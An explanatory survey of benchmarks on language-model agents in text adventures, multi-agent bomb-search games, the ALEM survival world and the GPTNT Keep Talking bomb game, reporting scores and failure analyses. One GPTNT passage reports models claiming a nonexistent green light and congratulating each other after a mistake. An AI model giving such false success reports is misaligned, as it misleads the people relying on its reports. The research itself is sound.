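In December 2025, the Center for AI Safety used *AI Safety Newsletter #66* to launch a dashboard that includes TextQuests' harm measure among six tests of risky behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average at the time on the dashboard's five text benchmarks, one of which covers text adventures.

In February 2026, Gerrits reported 40 runs of *Zork I* with models including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. No run scored more than about 75 of the 350 points in up to 500 moves, and including a detailed manual in the prompt made no difference. ChatGPT kept going back to open the mailbox it had already emptied. Gerrits interpreted this as a fundamental inability to monitor one's own thinking.

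Newer models have made that conclusion hard to defend. By December 2026, Cui and colleagues had added scores for two of them to TALES, which has become the closest thing TextQuests has to a successor. The hardest part of TALES is a set of 54 games that run in Jericho, including 17 of the 25 in TextQuests. The agent gets only a short prompt and no clues. The figures below are average percentages of each game's maximum score.

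| Player | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 |
| Written walkthrough | 58.2 | 95.8 |

These percentages measure points, so they are not comparable with the TextQuests ones, which measure checkpoints on the way to the end. They do show that a 100-step limit makes models look worse than they are, since even a player following a complete solution gets only 58.2% in that time. Earlier models had mostly stalled by then, whereas GPT-6 Astra continues to score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, scored 40 points in *Zork I* by step 71 and spent the rest of its 100 steps revisiting old rooms and retrying things that hadn't worked.

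It is still about 29 points behind the walkthrough after 500 steps. In 29 of the 54 games, it never reached the maximum score in five attempts, although the walkthrough reaches it within 500 steps in 21 of those 29. By contrast, most of the leading models already score 100% on the small generated TextWorld games.

### Published walkthroughs

Fans have been publishing complete solutions to Infocom's games for decades, and models' training data probably includes many of them. On the first step of *Zork I*, GPT-6 Astra's summary of its reasoning included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". A high score may therefore come from remembering a solution rather than discovering the world's hidden state. The same doubt applies to the two-player bomb game, because its manual is public.

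A model that remembers a game's solution can't necessarily carry it out, though. The hint booklets nearly doubled GPT-5's progress in August 2025, but they would have added little if it had been able to recall the solutions and carry them out. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test on graphical adventure games, GPT-4o could answer a question about what to do in one game but failed to do it when playing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of knowing the games in advance and played better.

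Cui and colleagues think that GPT-6 Astra differs from its predecessors more in how it recovers than in what it remembers. Earlier models would start on a remembered walkthrough and fall into loops after the first death or unexpected event, whereas Astra finds its place again and continues to the end. Recovering requires a form of state tracking, because the agent has to compare the current state of the game with the one the walkthrough assumes. But it requires much less exploration than playing an unknown game, and the two can't be told apart by score.

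Comparing well-documented games with obscure ones of the same kind is one way to measure how much models already know about a game. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) asked models factual questions about two official Pokémon games, *Red* and *Crystal*, and two fan-made modifications, *Brown* and *Prism*, which have far less written about them. Depending on the model, accuracy was between 60.5% and 100% on the official games and between 12% and 29% on the modifications, where much of the difference between strong and weak models also disappeared. The result shows how much models have read about famous games, but it is weak evidence of how well they would play the obscure ones, because a player can find the answers by exploring.

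Newly written games test that ability directly. In April 2026, the blogger derekjames made a ten-room adventure in which the player needs three keys to escape. Turning a crank in one room rotates a chamber elsewhere, opening some passages and closing others, and the player hears only a grinding noise. In June, derekjames reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that models had great difficulty connecting the crank with a change they discovered later in another room.

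Claude Opus 5 finished the game in August in 76 turns; a perfect player would need 48. According to *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, the model first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, but it went to look and found nothing changed. It then guessed that the crank worked a lock. On its way back from checking the lock, it noticed that a passage to the north had opened, so it corrected its notes and used the crank properly from then on. The game had no published solution for the model to remember, and derekjames also checked that no hints had leaked between parts of the system.

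This was one success on one small game, and the program around the model contributed some of it. The program kept a map, a list of hypotheses and a diagram of causes, and derekjames had refined it on the same game for four months, up to the night before. Cui and colleagues, who give their agents no such help, call for newly written games that stay out of training data.

ARC-AGI-3 provides broader evidence from games without a story. Its games are abstract, turn-based and new to the player, and an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It wrote down each game's rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the state. Astra can't have relied on a walkthrough, because the games were new to it, but they don't test whether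 an agent can find its way through hundreds of turns of prose.

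## Three agents searching rooms for five bombs

An agent with teammates has more to track than the lone player of a text adventure, because its teammates also change the world, often in rooms it cannot see.

The bomb search by Li and colleagues tests how language models handle hidden state. Three agents called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie play specialists on a search and rescue team. They have to find five bombs hidden somewhere in five rooms and cut each one's wires in the right order. The world is small enough to write out in full, and later researchers have reused and enlarged it.

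### Rules and scoring

The published prompt describes rooms numbered 0, 3, 5, 6 and 8. Room 0 has a corridor to each of the other four, and three more corridors join Rooms 3 and 8, Rooms 5 and 6, and Rooms 6 and 8. At the start of each trial, the program randomises the corridors, the agents' starting rooms, and the bombs' locations and colours.

A bomb has one, two or three phases. Each phase has a colour, and a cutter of that colour completes it. A red-green bomb, for instance, needs the red cutter first and then the green one. Two of the bombs have one phase, two have two, and one has three. Each phase is worth 10 points, so the maximum score is

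2 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 1 × 30 = 90.

The team scores points for a bomb only after fully defusing it. A team that runs out of time after making two of the three cuts on the largest bomb gets no points for those cuts.

Alpha carries a red and a green cutter, Bravo a green and a blue one, and Charlie a blue and a red one. Only one agent therefore has both cutters for any two-colour bomb. That agent can defuse it without help, but may be the one furthest away. A bomb with all three colours needs at least two agents to visit it.

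In each round, an agent moves to an adjacent room, inspects a bomb in its room to learn the colour sequence, or applies one of its cutters. Li and colleagues count nine possible actions: five rooms to move to, three cutter colours and one inspection. Most of these are impossible at any given moment. The agent can also send a message to both teammates. An episode ends when the team has defused all five bombs, when 30 rounds have passed, or when the agents get stuck repeating themselves. Because the limit is in rounds rather than seconds, slow reasoning isn't penalized as it is in the two-player bomb game.

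### Who can see each variable

| State variable | Changes during the episode? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| corridor[room, room] | no | everyone, from the prompt |
| cutters[agent] | no | everyone, from the prompt |
| location[agent, t] | yes | everyone |
| score[t] | yes | everyone |
| location[bomb] | no | agents in the same room |
| sequence[bomb] | no | an agent that inspects the bomb |
| remaining[bomb, t] | yes | an agent that inspects or cuts the bomb |

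The last three rows are the hidden state. Only the last row, the phases remaining on each bomb, can go out of date once an agent has seen it.

Agents can infer some of this from the score. When it rises by 30, they all know that the three-phase bomb has been defused, and because they can see each other's locations, they can often tell who made the last cut. A cut that only partly defuses a bomb does not change the score, so agents in other rooms have no sign of it.

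As with the coin in the two-room world, the agents would not know the whole state early in an episode even if they shared everything they had seen, so they have to divide up the search as well as share what they find.

### A cutter applied too late

The table shows three rounds of an invented episode on the map above. Alpha starts in Room 6 with bomb 4, Bravo in Room 0 with bomb 1, and Charlie in Room 3. They act in that order each round.

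| Round | Alpha | Bravo | Charlie | remaining[bomb 4] after the round | What Charlie believes remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inspects bomb 4; tells the team it is in Room 6 and needs red, then blue | inspects bomb 1, which needs green | moves to Room 8, finds no bomb | red, blue | unknown |
| 2 | cuts red, sends no message | cuts green and finishes bomb 1; score rises to 10 | reads Alpha's message, moves to Room 6 | blue | red, blue (false) |
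| 3 | moves to Room 5 | moves to Room 3 | applies the red cutter, which fails | blue | blue |

Alpha cannot finish bomb 4 without a blue cutter, and Charlie has both colours, so it makes sense for Charlie to come. Alpha makes the first cut while it waits. That cut makes Alpha's earlier message out of date, but Charlie has no way of knowing this. In round 3 Charlie sees bomb 4 in the room and a score of 10, which is what it would see if nobody had touched the bomb. It acts on its outdated belief and wastes a round.

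One short message would have prevented this, as in the two-room world. Inspecting the bomb before cutting would not have helped Charlie, because inspecting also takes a round.

### Templates, keywords and error messages

Li and colleagues first built the game for reinforcement-learning agents, which exchange numbers with it. A rule-based text interface lets language models play. Each round, the interface fills in sentence templates with variables from the game to show an agent the round number, the team score, the result of its last action, the contents of its room, its teammates' locations and any messages. The agent replies in a fixed format with one action and one message, and the interface identifies the action by keywords such as "Move to Room 3".

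Messages go to the whole team, and teammates read them in the next round. Agents have no other direct way to share what they have seen or done. The prompt warns each agent that its teammates will not know about its actions unless it tells them.

When an agent tries something impossible, the interface returns one of six error messages. One is a general notice that the action is invalid. The others tell the agent that:

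- the room it wants to enter is not adjacent, so it should consider a detour;
- there is no bomb in its room to inspect;
- there is no bomb in its room to defuse;
- it does not have that cutter and could ask a teammate who does;
- the cutter is the wrong colour for this bomb, whose sequence the message then gives.

The error message for using the wrong cutter leaks hidden information. An agent is supposed to spend a round inspecting a bomb to learn its sequence, but it could apply a cutter without inspecting first. If the colour is right, the agent has made the first cut. If it is wrong, the error message reveals what an inspection would have. Guessing is therefore never worse than inspecting, and sometimes saves a round. The reward scheme for the reinforcement-learning agents penalises setting off a bomb with the wrong cutter, which would make guessing risky, but the error message in the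 text version is only an instruction to use another colour first. Li and colleagues do not report any model exploiting the leak.

### What written belief states added

The experiments used the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which Li and colleagues call ChatGPT. Each agent could take in only 4,096 tokens, enough for the rules and the previous two rounds. An agent that inspected a bomb in round 3 would no longer have the result in round 6, unless someone had mentioned it since.

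To make up for this, some GPT-4 agents kept a written belief state, which they updated after every observation and carried forward. It began as a form with entries for the agent's role, the round and score, its latest observation, its teammates' locations, the corridors, each bomb's location and sequence, everyone's cutters and the available actions. The form included no rules for updating these entries.

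The language-model teams were compared with two other kinds of team. One had trained on the task by reinforcement learning for 45 million steps. The other was controlled by a planner that saw the whole world state and chose all three agents' moves together. Each language-model team completed three trials.

| Team | Score | Rounds | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 38 | 30.0 | – |
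| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with written belief state | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 90 | 11.0 | – |
| Planner that sees everything | 90 | 6.0 | – |

ChatGPT did little better than random actions, whose scores varied widely (standard deviation 14.7). GPT-4 always defused every bomb, but without notes it needed almost all the available time. With notes it was about as fast as the trained team, and the gap of 1.3 rounds was smaller than the standard deviation of GPT-4's own three trials, which was 2.0.

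The planner never has to search or inspect, so its six rounds are not a fair target for the others. Six rounds may also not be the minimum, because the planner guarantees an optimal score but not the fewest rounds. The trained team better shows what agents can do when they see only part of the world.

Without notes, GPT-4 agents tried to enter rooms with no connecting corridor and to use cutters they didn't have, even though the prompt contained the map and the list of tools. They also made legal but pointless moves, such as searching for a bomb the team had already defused. Sometimes they announced a bomb's colours without having inspected it, and this mistake can spread because teammates have no reason to doubt the message.

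The belief state recorded what the agent had discovered, but it also repeated the map, the tools and the permitted actions close to the point where the agent had to choose, so its effect is hard to interpret. The repetition alone could explain why fewer actions were invalid, but it is less likely to explain the whole gain in speed. Without the belief state, the three agents took about 85 actions over 28.3 rounds, of which about 61 were valid. With it, they took about 37, of which about 32 were valid. They finished the same job with about half as many valid actions, so they must have wasted fewer of them.

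The form also contained a mistake, since its list of corridors left out the one between Rooms 3 and 8 that the prompt includes. In the invented episode, trusting the form would have led Charlie to go from Room 3 to Room 8 through Room 0 and arrive a round later. A written belief state can be wrong from the start, and an agent that reads it every round may never check it against the rules.

Li and colleagues planned to test both models with and without notes, but their results do not include ChatGPT with notes, so it is unclear whether a weaker model could have kept a belief state accurate enough to be useful. A program could also keep the notes for the agent, as in some tests with the card game Hanabi. Models now accept far longer prompts, so an agent could reread the whole episode. Some of the gain in 2023 came from giving GPT-4 a memory longer than two rounds, and a model that already has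 one should gain less from notes.

In the teams with notes, Alpha also acted as leader and gave the others tasks, although the prompt didn't put it in charge.

*EgoSocialArena* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reused the task with five maps and a limit of 10 rounds. Both the GPT-4 team with notes and the trained team would typically have run out of time under that limit. The score therefore depends on how fast a team works, whereas with 30 rounds GPT-4 scored 90 with or without notes.

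### Questions about what teammates know

Li and colleagues also tested the agents' *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others know, believe and intend. After each action, they asked the agent a question about who knew of the result. The questions covered a room's contents, a bomb's colour sequence, a change in a bomb's state and the completion of a phase, each at three levels.

| Level | Example | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with notes |
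|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | Do you know the sequence of bomb 4? | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| First order | Does Charlie know the sequence of bomb 4? | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Second order | Is Charlie aware that you know the sequence of bomb 4? | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Human annotators judged the answers using the full history of actions and messages. They considered whether the teammate had been in the room and seen the result, whether it had visited the room before, and whether anyone had told it. The first two points could be settled from the program's location log, but the messages require a human reader and caused most of the difficulty.

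In one case, Alpha told the team it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach from its location. The question was whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew the contents of Room 8. Alpha did not know them, but Charlie might have believed it did because of the message. Charlie could also see Alpha's location, however, and might have worked out that Alpha had never arrived. The annotators' reference answer included all of this. The GPT-4 agent with notes replied that Charlie might assume Alpha would eventually learn the contents, and missed that Alpha had not reached the room.

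In a simpler case, the models had to say whether Charlie knew the current contents of Room 5. Charlie had been in the room and left, and Alpha was now there. GPT-4 correctly answered that Charlie did not know the current contents, only what had been there before it left. ChatGPT overlooked Charlie's earlier visit.

ChatGPT scored 11.6% on second-order questions, far below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Most likely, most of these questions had the same correct answer and ChatGPT usually gave the other one. If so, a model that usually gave the more common answer could have scored well without any insight into its teammates, and a high score on these questions is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the correct answers were "yes".

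The three teams also faced different questions, which depended on what happened in each team's game. The team with notes finished in less than half the time, so its agents had shorter histories to reason about. Its higher scores may partly reflect easier questions.

Each agent's notes recorded only its beliefs about the world, not what its teammates believed. Li and colleagues suggest adding a section for each teammate. Alpha's entry for what Charlie knows could then be compared with Charlie's own notes, without the need for questions or annotators. In the invented episode, Alpha's entry would have included "Charlie thinks red comes first", and Alpha might have noticed that its own cut had made this false.

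Later tests of this ability have had mixed results. Hou and colleagues found that models reason better about others' beliefs when a story addresses the model as "you" than when it describes other people, so scores from inside a game may not be comparable with scores on stories. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* adapts two classic psychological experiments to a word game and reports that the leading reasoning models of the time did significantly worse on them than older models.

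An agent that knows what information its teammate lacks still has to share it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tests this with 65 problems whose facts are divided among several agents. On average across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts solved 80.7% of the problems, while groups that had to share them solved 30.1%. The gap remained when groups talked for longer, and it was wider for larger groups. Agents could use a fact once someone had disclosed it, which suggests that the weak step is disclosure.

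### From five rooms to a hundred

The five-room map leaves little to explore, because an agent can reach any other room from Room 0 in one move and no two rooms are more than two moves apart. In *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability*, Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe (2026) kept the three agents, the five bombs and the maximum of 90 points, but increased the number of rooms in steps up to 100 and raised the limit to 100 rounds. Their agents also filled in a belief form every round. The results for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, were as follows.

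| Rooms | Valid actions | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.8% | 13.0 | 90.0 |
| 8 | 97.2% | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| 16 | 98.8% | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| 53 | 95.3% | 79.3 | 83.3 |
| 100 | 90.3% | 100.0 | 20.0 |

With 100 rooms, the team typically earned only enough points for one two-phase bomb or two single-phase ones, yet more than 90% of its actions were valid. The agents knew which rooms they could enter and which cutters they had, but they did not reach and defuse the bombs in time. The percentage of valid actions is a poor measure of progress because it counts moves such as entering a room that a teammate searched ten rounds ago.

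The interface gave every agent a complete description of the map in every round, so they never had to discover the corridors. They did have to plan routes over a long list of connections, remember which rooms the team had covered and agree on who would go where. Gama and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to planning over long text.

Some of it may have happened simply because the bombs' locations were still hidden and a larger map takes longer to search. Three agents that entered a new room with every move would need about 33 rounds to see all 100 rooms, and the corridors would normally make them retrace some steps. That leaves many of the 100 rounds spare, but the study includes no planner or search algorithm on the same maps to show how many. It also does not give the number of trials, and the results with 53 rooms varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 rounds.

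The older Llama-3.1-70B failed mostly by making moves that the game would not accept, which was never o4-mini's main problem. A score alone would not distinguish the two failures. With five rooms, 62.9% of Llama's actions were valid and it scored 80. With 53 rooms, only 12.8% were valid and it scored 6.7.

### ALEM, a survival world for teams

The bomb search never requires two agents to act at the same moment. If Charlie reaches a partly defused bomb five rounds late, the remaining wire is still there. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) presents ALEM, an environment where timing matters. A warrior, a forager and a miner gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels, for up to 10,000 steps. A program generates a new world for each episode.

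Each agent sees the area around it and its teammates' health and positions. Its prompt also contains its last eight observations and actions. It can send the team a message of up to 400 characters and keep private notes of up to 1,000 characters. These notes are similar to the written belief state in the bomb search.

Some trees, ores, monsters and building sites need more than one agent. A *synchronous* task requires two or three agents to stand on different sides of the target and act in the same step. In a *handover*, one agent starts the job and another has to finish it within a set time, at most 17 steps on the easy setting and 6 on the hard one. When such a target is in view, the observation includes the number of agents needed. An agent can try work outside its own role, but on the hard setting such attempts succeed only 10% of the time.

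Tessera and colleagues score achievements that need coordination separately from the rest, each as a percentage of the maximum. These are the results on the hard setting.

| Team | Ordinary achievements | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning, 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
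| Script that sees the full state | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as Gemini at ordinary tasks but far worse at joint ones, so a model can play the game well without cooperating well. The table's 13 models include no Claude or GPT-6 models, so it does not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The human result comes from a single session, which the players stopped after 455 steps with everyone still alive. They would probably have scored more had they continued.

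The script in the fifth row has the same advantage as the planner in the bomb search. It is given the whole map, every monster's position and what each target requires, and it moves all three players. On the easy setting it scored 31.1% in total, more than the human team's 26.6%. On the hard setting it did worse than Gemini, which was shown only part of the world. Tessera and colleagues wrote the script by hand and do not present it as the best possible play. Still, its result shows that removing the hidden state does not make this world easy. In the bomb search, by contrast, the planner finished in barely half as many rounds as the next best team.

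To test what the agents' coordination depended on, Tessera and colleagues removed one ability at a time. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and the smaller Gemma-4-31B's fell from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their scores on ordinary achievements changed much less. The agents used messages mainly to announce what they were doing and to assign tasks. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained a question, even though asking is the obvious way to find out what a teammate can see.

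Removing the private notes had a smaller effect. Gemini's coordination score fell to 13.1%, and Gemma's barely changed. On the hard setting, Gemini often used its notes to write out its next moves, sometimes step by step, including when it predicted that a teammate would request wood. Gemma usually summarised its position and status, much of which would appear again in the next observation. Neither wrote much about past events, such as a failed attempt or a route it had already tried. In the bomb search, the notes that helped were records of what the agent had observed. Here the prompt already contained the last eight observations, and Gemini, the model that gained from its notes, used them to plan.

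All these teams consisted of three copies of one model. Tessera and colleagues also tried six mixed teams, and each coordinated worse than its members had on average when playing with copies of themselves, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points. They suggest that different models may plan different distances ahead or follow different conventions in their messages. The assignment of roles also mattered. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after all three models exchanged roles, with Gemini as the miner.

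## Two models defusing one bomb against a running clock

GPTNT, the test by Parekh and colleagues, measures time in seconds rather than in rounds, as the bomb search does. It runs on *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a commercial video game from 2015 in which two players disarm a bomb. The *Defuser* can see and handle the bomb but has no instructions, while the *Expert* has the manual but can't see the bomb. In GPTNT, both players are language models that accept images, and they communicate only through text messages.

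In the bomb search, every agent knew the rules but lacked part of the world state. In this game, the manual lists which action solves each puzzle, so it describes part of the transition rule. The Defuser can look at the state but doesn't know that rule, while the Expert knows the rule but nothing about the state. Knowledge of real bombs doesn't help either of them, because the rules are specific to the game.

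### Modules, strikes and seeds

The bomb is a box with puzzles, or *modules*, on its front and back. The modules come in eleven types and can be solved in any order, and a light on each one turns green when the players solve it. On the Wires module, for example, the Defuser has to cut one wire. Which one depends on the number, colours and order of the wires and on the bomb's serial number. The serial number is on one of the bomb's narrow sides, among batteries, ports and indicator lights, so the Defuser has to turn the bomb to read it.

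Each mistake adds a strike. The first two strikes make the countdown run faster, and the third ends the episode. A pair can fail by *strikeout*, usually because it acted on a false belief, or by *timeout*, because it talked or acted too slowly.

| State variable or rule | Changes during the episode? | Defuser | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| what each module displays | in some modules | sees it when facing the module | only from messages |
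| serial number, batteries, ports, indicators | no | sees them after turning the bomb | only from messages |
| solved[module, t] | yes | sees the light | only from messages |
| strikes[t] and time left[t] | yes | sees them when the timer is in view | only from messages |
| how to solve each module | no | only from messages | reads it in the manual |

The changing entries can mislead the Expert just as the half-defused bomb misled Charlie. On the Simon Says module, the right answer depends on the number of strikes, so an Expert that has not heard about the latest strike may give instructions that were correct before it.

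The game generates each bomb from a *seed*, a number that always produces the same bomb. Parekh and colleagues fixed the seeds so that every pair faced the same bombs. The seed changes the wires and symbols but never the manual, so a player that already knows the manual can use it on any bomb.

### Two frames and two clocks

On each turn, the Defuser receives the current screenshot and the one before it. It can tell whether its last action worked only by comparing the two. Older screenshots drop out of its prompt, so its only record of them is what it wrote in its thoughts or messages. For Simon Says and Morse Code, two modules with flashing lights, it receives 16 frames taken a quarter of a second apart.

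An early version of the program answered every action with "Final response processed," which models took as confirmation of success. After a mistake, the Defuser would report a nonexistent green light, and the two players would congratulate each other for several turns while the countdown continued. Parekh and colleagues removed the reply.

The Defuser can click, hold or release part of the bomb, turn the bomb, zoom in or out, send a message, or wait. It can do only one of these per turn, so it can't send a message while working on the bomb. The program labels the clickable parts with letters. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 chose the right part 80.4% of the time with these labels and 4.5% of the time when it had to give screen coordinates. The Expert receives the manual as text and page images, and can only send messages or wait. The program that runs the Expert has no connection to the game,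 so the Expert can get information about the bomb only from the Defuser.

The test has two time modes. In real time, the countdown never pauses and neither player waits for the other. If the Defuser takes ten seconds to reply, the countdown drops by ten seconds, and the Expert may take several turns during that time. The Defuser receives the Expert's messages when it starts its next turn.

In the stopped-clock setting, the game pauses while either model generates text, and the players alternate turns. Each Defuser turn takes about three seconds of game time, whatever the Defuser does, and Expert turns take none, so a five-minute mission allows roughly 100 Defuser turns.

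### Working through a keypad

The Keypad module has four buttons marked with unfamiliar symbols. The manual lists symbols in six columns. The Expert has to find the column that contains all four, and the Defuser has to press the buttons in the order their symbols appear in that column. In this invented example, the symbols are a star, a Q-like shape, a paragraph sign and a letter from the Pashto alphabet.

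| Step | What happens | Who lacks what afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Defuser zooms in and sees the four symbols. | The Defuser lacks the order. The Expert doesn't know that the bomb has a keypad. |
| 2 | The Defuser describes a star, a Q, a paragraph sign and a magnet. | The Expert finds the first three in two different columns and a magnet in neither. |
| 3 | The Expert asks whether the magnet could also be a smiling face. | Only the Defuser can check. |
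| 4 | The Defuser looks again and confirms it. | The Expert now knows the column. The Defuser still lacks the order. |
| 5 | The Expert gives the order: Q, smiling face, star, paragraph sign. | The Defuser has all it needs. |
| 6–9 | The Defuser presses the four buttons and the light turns green. | The Expert doesn't know that the module is solved. |

In the experiments, when Parekh and colleagues asked models to describe the Pashto letter, Gemini and GPT-5.2 called it a smiley face and Qwen called it a magnet. For more than half of the symbols, no two models gave the same description. They all agreed only on the star. An Expert that picked one of the two columns at step 3 without asking would have risked a strike.

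The Defuser's seven turns here use 21 seconds with the clock stopped, well within the basic limit of 54 seconds for a bomb with only a keypad. In real time, the Expert's two replies count as well. If each of the nine turns took six seconds, the pair would use all 54 seconds.

### Ten missions without a success

Parekh and colleagues tested five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, and two smaller open models, Qwen3.5 and InternVL 3.5. Two copies of each model attempted ten missions together. The missions have three or four modules each, 34 in all, and a time limit of three or five minutes. They come from the second and third of the game's seven difficulty levels. Ten pairs of people played the same missions, and nine of the 20 people had never played the game.

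No model completed a mission in real time. Sonnet solved the most modules of any model, five of the 34. The five models together solved 15, fewer than the weakest human pair, which solved 18. Human pairs completed 2.8 missions and solved 20.8 modules on average. The best pair completed six missions, and nobody completed either of the two hardest.

With the clock stopped, Sonnet and GPT-5.2 each completed one mission, and the models solved about twice as many modules as they had in real time. GPT-5.2 had run out of time in nine of its ten real-time missions, but seven of its nine failures with the clock stopped were strikeouts. The countdown had therefore often ended its missions before it could make enough mistakes to strike out.

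### Bombs with a single module

To find out where the models fail, Parekh and colleagues gave them 110 single-module bombs, ten for each type of module. The table shows the average success of the five models, each playing with a copy of itself.

| Module | What the pair has to do | Clock running | Clock stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wires | find the one wire to cut | 34% | 48% |
| Button | press a button, or hold it and release it at the right time | 30% | 48% |
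| Keypad | match four symbols to a column | 18% | 36% |
| Memory | recall earlier buttons over five stages | 10% | 44% |
| Passwords | turn letters until they spell a listed word | 4% | 38% |
| Who's On First | look up easily confused words in three stages | 4% | 24% |
| Complicated Wires | apply a Venn diagram to each wire | 0% | 12% |
| Simon Says | respond to a growing sequence of coloured flashes | 0% | 6% |
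| Maze | steer through a grid whose walls only the manual shows | 0% | 4% |
| Morse Code | decode a blinking word | 4% | 4% |
| Wire Sequence | count wires of each colour across several panels | 0% | 4% |
| All modules | | 9.5% | 24.4% |

On some modules, the models failed mostly because they ran out of time. Sonnet solved 20% of the Passwords bombs in real time and all of them with the clock stopped. It needed about 44 clicks on average but had time for only about 34. Stopping the clock also changed how the models ranked overall. Gemini did best in real time, with 14.5%, but with the clock stopped it reached only 20.9%, far behind Sonnet at 39.1% and GPT-5.2 at 38.2%.

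Simon Says, Maze, Morse Code and Wire Sequence stayed at 6% or below even with the clock stopped. Parekh and colleagues attribute this to poor state tracking, because all four require the players to keep a record of information that the screen never shows in full. In Wire Sequence, for example, the right cut depends on how many red, blue or black wires have appeared so far. They argue that in Maze and Wire Sequence, the players lose details they never mention in the dialogue, while in Simon Says and Morse Code, the Defuser struggles to combine a series of frames within a single turn.

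The result on Memory supports this explanation. People find Memory difficult because the buttons shuffle after each press and later rules refer back to earlier stages. It was one of the easier modules for the models. Parekh and colleagues point out that the Defuser sends each observation as text, which the Expert can look up later. The box task also suggested that models are better at searching a text when asked than at keeping a running record.

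Other weaknesses also contribute to the failures. The models scored only 12% on Complicated Wires, which needs little memory. In separate questions about single screenshots, they answered 46.0% of the counting questions correctly, and a player that miscounts the wires on one panel will have the wrong total even if it remembers every count. In two of the published games, Qwen and InternVL described a Wire Sequence module as a clock, so they had no wire count to forget. No experiment gave a pair a correct written record of the maze or the wire count, which would show how much of the failure is due to tracking.

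### Different models as partners

Parekh and colleagues also tried every combination of the five models on the single-module bombs, with the clock stopped. Each figure is the percentage of 110 bombs that the pair defused.

| Defuser | Sonnet as Expert | Gemini as Expert | GPT-5.2 as Expert | InternVL as Expert | Qwen as Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 39.1 | 40.9 | 32.7 | 20.9 | 23.6 |
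| Gemini | 37.3 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| InternVL | 10.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen | 16.4 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 10.9 |

The choice of Defuser matters more than the choice of Expert. Averaged over all partners, success ranged from 8.9% to 31.5% across Defusers and from 15.5% to 28.0% across Experts. As Defuser, InternVL never exceeded 12.7% with any Expert, and 28.4% of its attempts to touch a module failed because it named a label that was not on the screen. A good Expert can help a Defuser that sees well enough. Gemini's success rate rose from 20.9% to 37.3% with Sonnet as its Expert. That pair was the best, but it defused only two more bombs than Sonnet paired with itself, too few to show that Sonnet and Gemini work especially well together.

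Pairs of different models averaged 20.0%, compared with 24.4% for pairs of copies of the same model. Mixed teams in ALEM, the survival world, also did slightly worse than teams of copies. Models may more easily understand descriptions they would have written themselves, as with the smiley face and the magnet, but neither study tests this directly.

More talk did not make up for the difference. Pairs of different models spent slightly more of the game on messages than pairs of the same model, and both players sent more messages in games that ended in a strikeout than in games they won. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, found something similar in games where each model has private information. They gave pairs a fixed token budget, spread over different numbers of turns. Conversation often did no better than having one agent summarise what it knew and the other act on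 that summary immediately.

Conversation helps only if one of the models notices what is unclear. Parekh and colleagues showed models screenshots with questions that had no single answer, such as one about "the button" when there were several. The models recognised only 7.3% of these questions as ambiguous, but they caught 68.4% of questions about something that wasn't in the screenshot. Experts were better at noticing incomplete descriptions (46.6%), but in a real game they may never learn that a description fits two buttons.

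Some players mixed up what each role could see. GPT-5.2, as Expert, repeatedly told Sonnet to compare the symbols on a keypad with the columns in the manual, and Sonnet replied that it had no manual. Both prompts explain the roles, so missing information did not cause the mistake. High scores on separate skills did not prevent such problems either. Gemini had the best average on the questions about the manual and screenshots but was only a middling player.

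### What happens after a strike

Across all 25 pairings, the players earned at least one strike in 56% of the single-module games with the clock stopped. The next event was most often another strike, though a few pairs solved the module after one or even two strikes. Among human pairs, eight of the 28 completed missions included at least one strike.

A strike appears as a red cross above the timer and a brief red flash on the module. If the Defuser overlooks it or doesn't mention it, the Expert continues as if the last instruction had worked. Alternatively, the players may see the strike but repeat the same faulty reasoning. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

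In games that ran out of time, the Defuser spent 45% of its turns rotating the bomb or zooming in and out, compared with 19% in games it won, and it touched the modules about half as often. The Expert waited on 70% of its turns, and neither player used that time to send a question about what was wrong.

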